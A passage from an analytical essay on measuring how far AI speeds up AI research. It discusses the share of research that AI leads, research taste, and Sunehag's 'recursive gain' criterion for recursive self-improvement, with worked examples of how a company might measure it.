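The wider capability indices also show no break matching the one in the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output when working on a problem. If so, a large improvement in predicting text may produce a smaller one in solving problems. The fall in loss is strong evidence that a large AI company can still find big improvements to its base learner or its training data, but it reveals little about who or what found them.

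### How much of the research AI leads

Another approach is to estimate how much of a company's research its own AI leads. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The share of research that AI leads doesn't directly measure how much it speeds research up. If AI led a quarter of a company's research and did that quarter instantly, while everything else went on as before, research as a whole would go only about a third faster. To double the pace, AI would have to lead half of the research, unless it also helped with the projects that people still led.

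AI's share of a company's research can also rise without adding much value. As AI makes some kinds of research easier, the company will do more of them, including projects that were not worth a person's time, and they will make up a larger part of the total.

Todd's dates are possible, but companies tend to hand the easiest work to AI first. METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR they had seen early signs of AI doing so.

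### Solving problems and choosing them

Cunningham and colleagues mention "lack of taste" as one reason AI research might continue to need people. Taste here means judging which ideas are worth testing, and it matters less when an AI can score its own attempts.

Suppose a developer asks AI agents to make a small model less likely to flatter its users. If the agents can measure flattery, they can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that work, so they need little judgement about which to try first.

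Choosing between two proposals for a year of research is harder, because nobody can score either until the work is well under way. A company could test a model for this judgement by showing it many pairs of proposals and comparing its choices with those of experienced researchers.

The test would need many pairs. With 100 pairs, random guessing would agree with the researchers between about 40 and 60 times in 95% of tests, so a model that agreed 60 times would be barely distinguishable from guessing. The researchers' choices also reflect only their preferences, and a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right about which project would have worked.

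A lack of research taste matters more when experiments take more time and chips. A company that can test two proposals in an afternoon doesn't need to know beforehand which is better. But if each test takes a month and a large share of the company's chips, a poor choice wastes both, and a thousand more AI researchers with poor judgement would mostly add to the queue of experiments waiting to run. This could keep people in charge of large training runs for some time after AI has taken over the small ones. It could also change quickly, because developers can train models on the record of which projects succeeded.

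### Does each model make the next improvement cheaper?

None of these measurements include how much work the AI system does to make each improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a criterion that would. Peter Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes reaching a result through a great deal of work, which he calls grind, from being able to reach it with little, which he calls grasp. He describes how OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A system that could find a comparable proof with a hundredth of the computation, given the same information, would have a better grasp of the task.

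Sunehag applies the same idea to the task of improving AI. A system achieves positive *recursive gain* if the system it helps build needs less work to reach a comparable further improvement, or gets a larger one from the same resources and information. He counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue from one system to the next. This is stricter than the usual definition, which requires only that each system helps build a better one.

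Whether a process meets the criterion can depend on whether "comparable" improvements are equal percentage gains or equal absolute gains. If AI does all the work on a fixed supply of computing power and the feedback exponent is 0.8, each doubling of capability takes about 15% more work than the last, so the process fails on the percentage reading. On the absolute reading, the work needed for a given gain falls by 43% each time capability doubles, so the process easily passes. Percentage gains are the right measure for predicting an explosion. On that measure, when AI does all the work on fixed computing power, recursive gain is positive exactly when the feedback exponent is above 1.

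An AI company could measure the recursive gain by asking a model to make its own training method 10% more efficient without human help, and recording how much computing power it used. The company would then give the same task to the model's successor, starting from the successor's better method. If the first model needs 100 units of computing power and the second needs 130, the recursive gain is negative, even though the second model may be a much better researcher.

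To find out, the company could also have the second model start from the old method. If it then needs only 50 units, it is twice as efficient a researcher as its predecessor, but the next improvement is 2.6 times as hard to find. The company would have to make sure that the second model hadn't seen the answers in its training data. These numbers are invented, but with real ones the company could separate how much better the learner gets from how much harder its task becomes, the two quantities that critics and sceptics have been arguing about.

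Progress can accelerate in calendar time even when recursive gain is negative. Sunehag points out that each improvement may take more computation but less human effort, in which case it will arrive sooner if people were the limiting factor. Better models can also help prepare more code and practice tasks for training the next ones. So Anthropic's doubled pace is compatible with either positive or negative recursive gain.

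The prediction that AI help can speed up a firm's progress without faster growth in computing power has therefore passed its only serious test. That test covered well-specified tasks at one company, and much of the evidence is not public. Nobody has published a test of whether doubling times get shorter when staff and computing power stay fixed, or of whether each model reduces the resources needed for the next improvement.

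More data from Anthropic would help even without a special experiment. By October 2027, its index will cover a second year since the speed-up began. If progress has slowed to about 1.3 times the old rate, AI will look like a very good tool used by an ordinary firm. If progress has reached three or four times the old rate, with computing power and staff growing no faster than before, there will be no precedent for it in the history of other firms.
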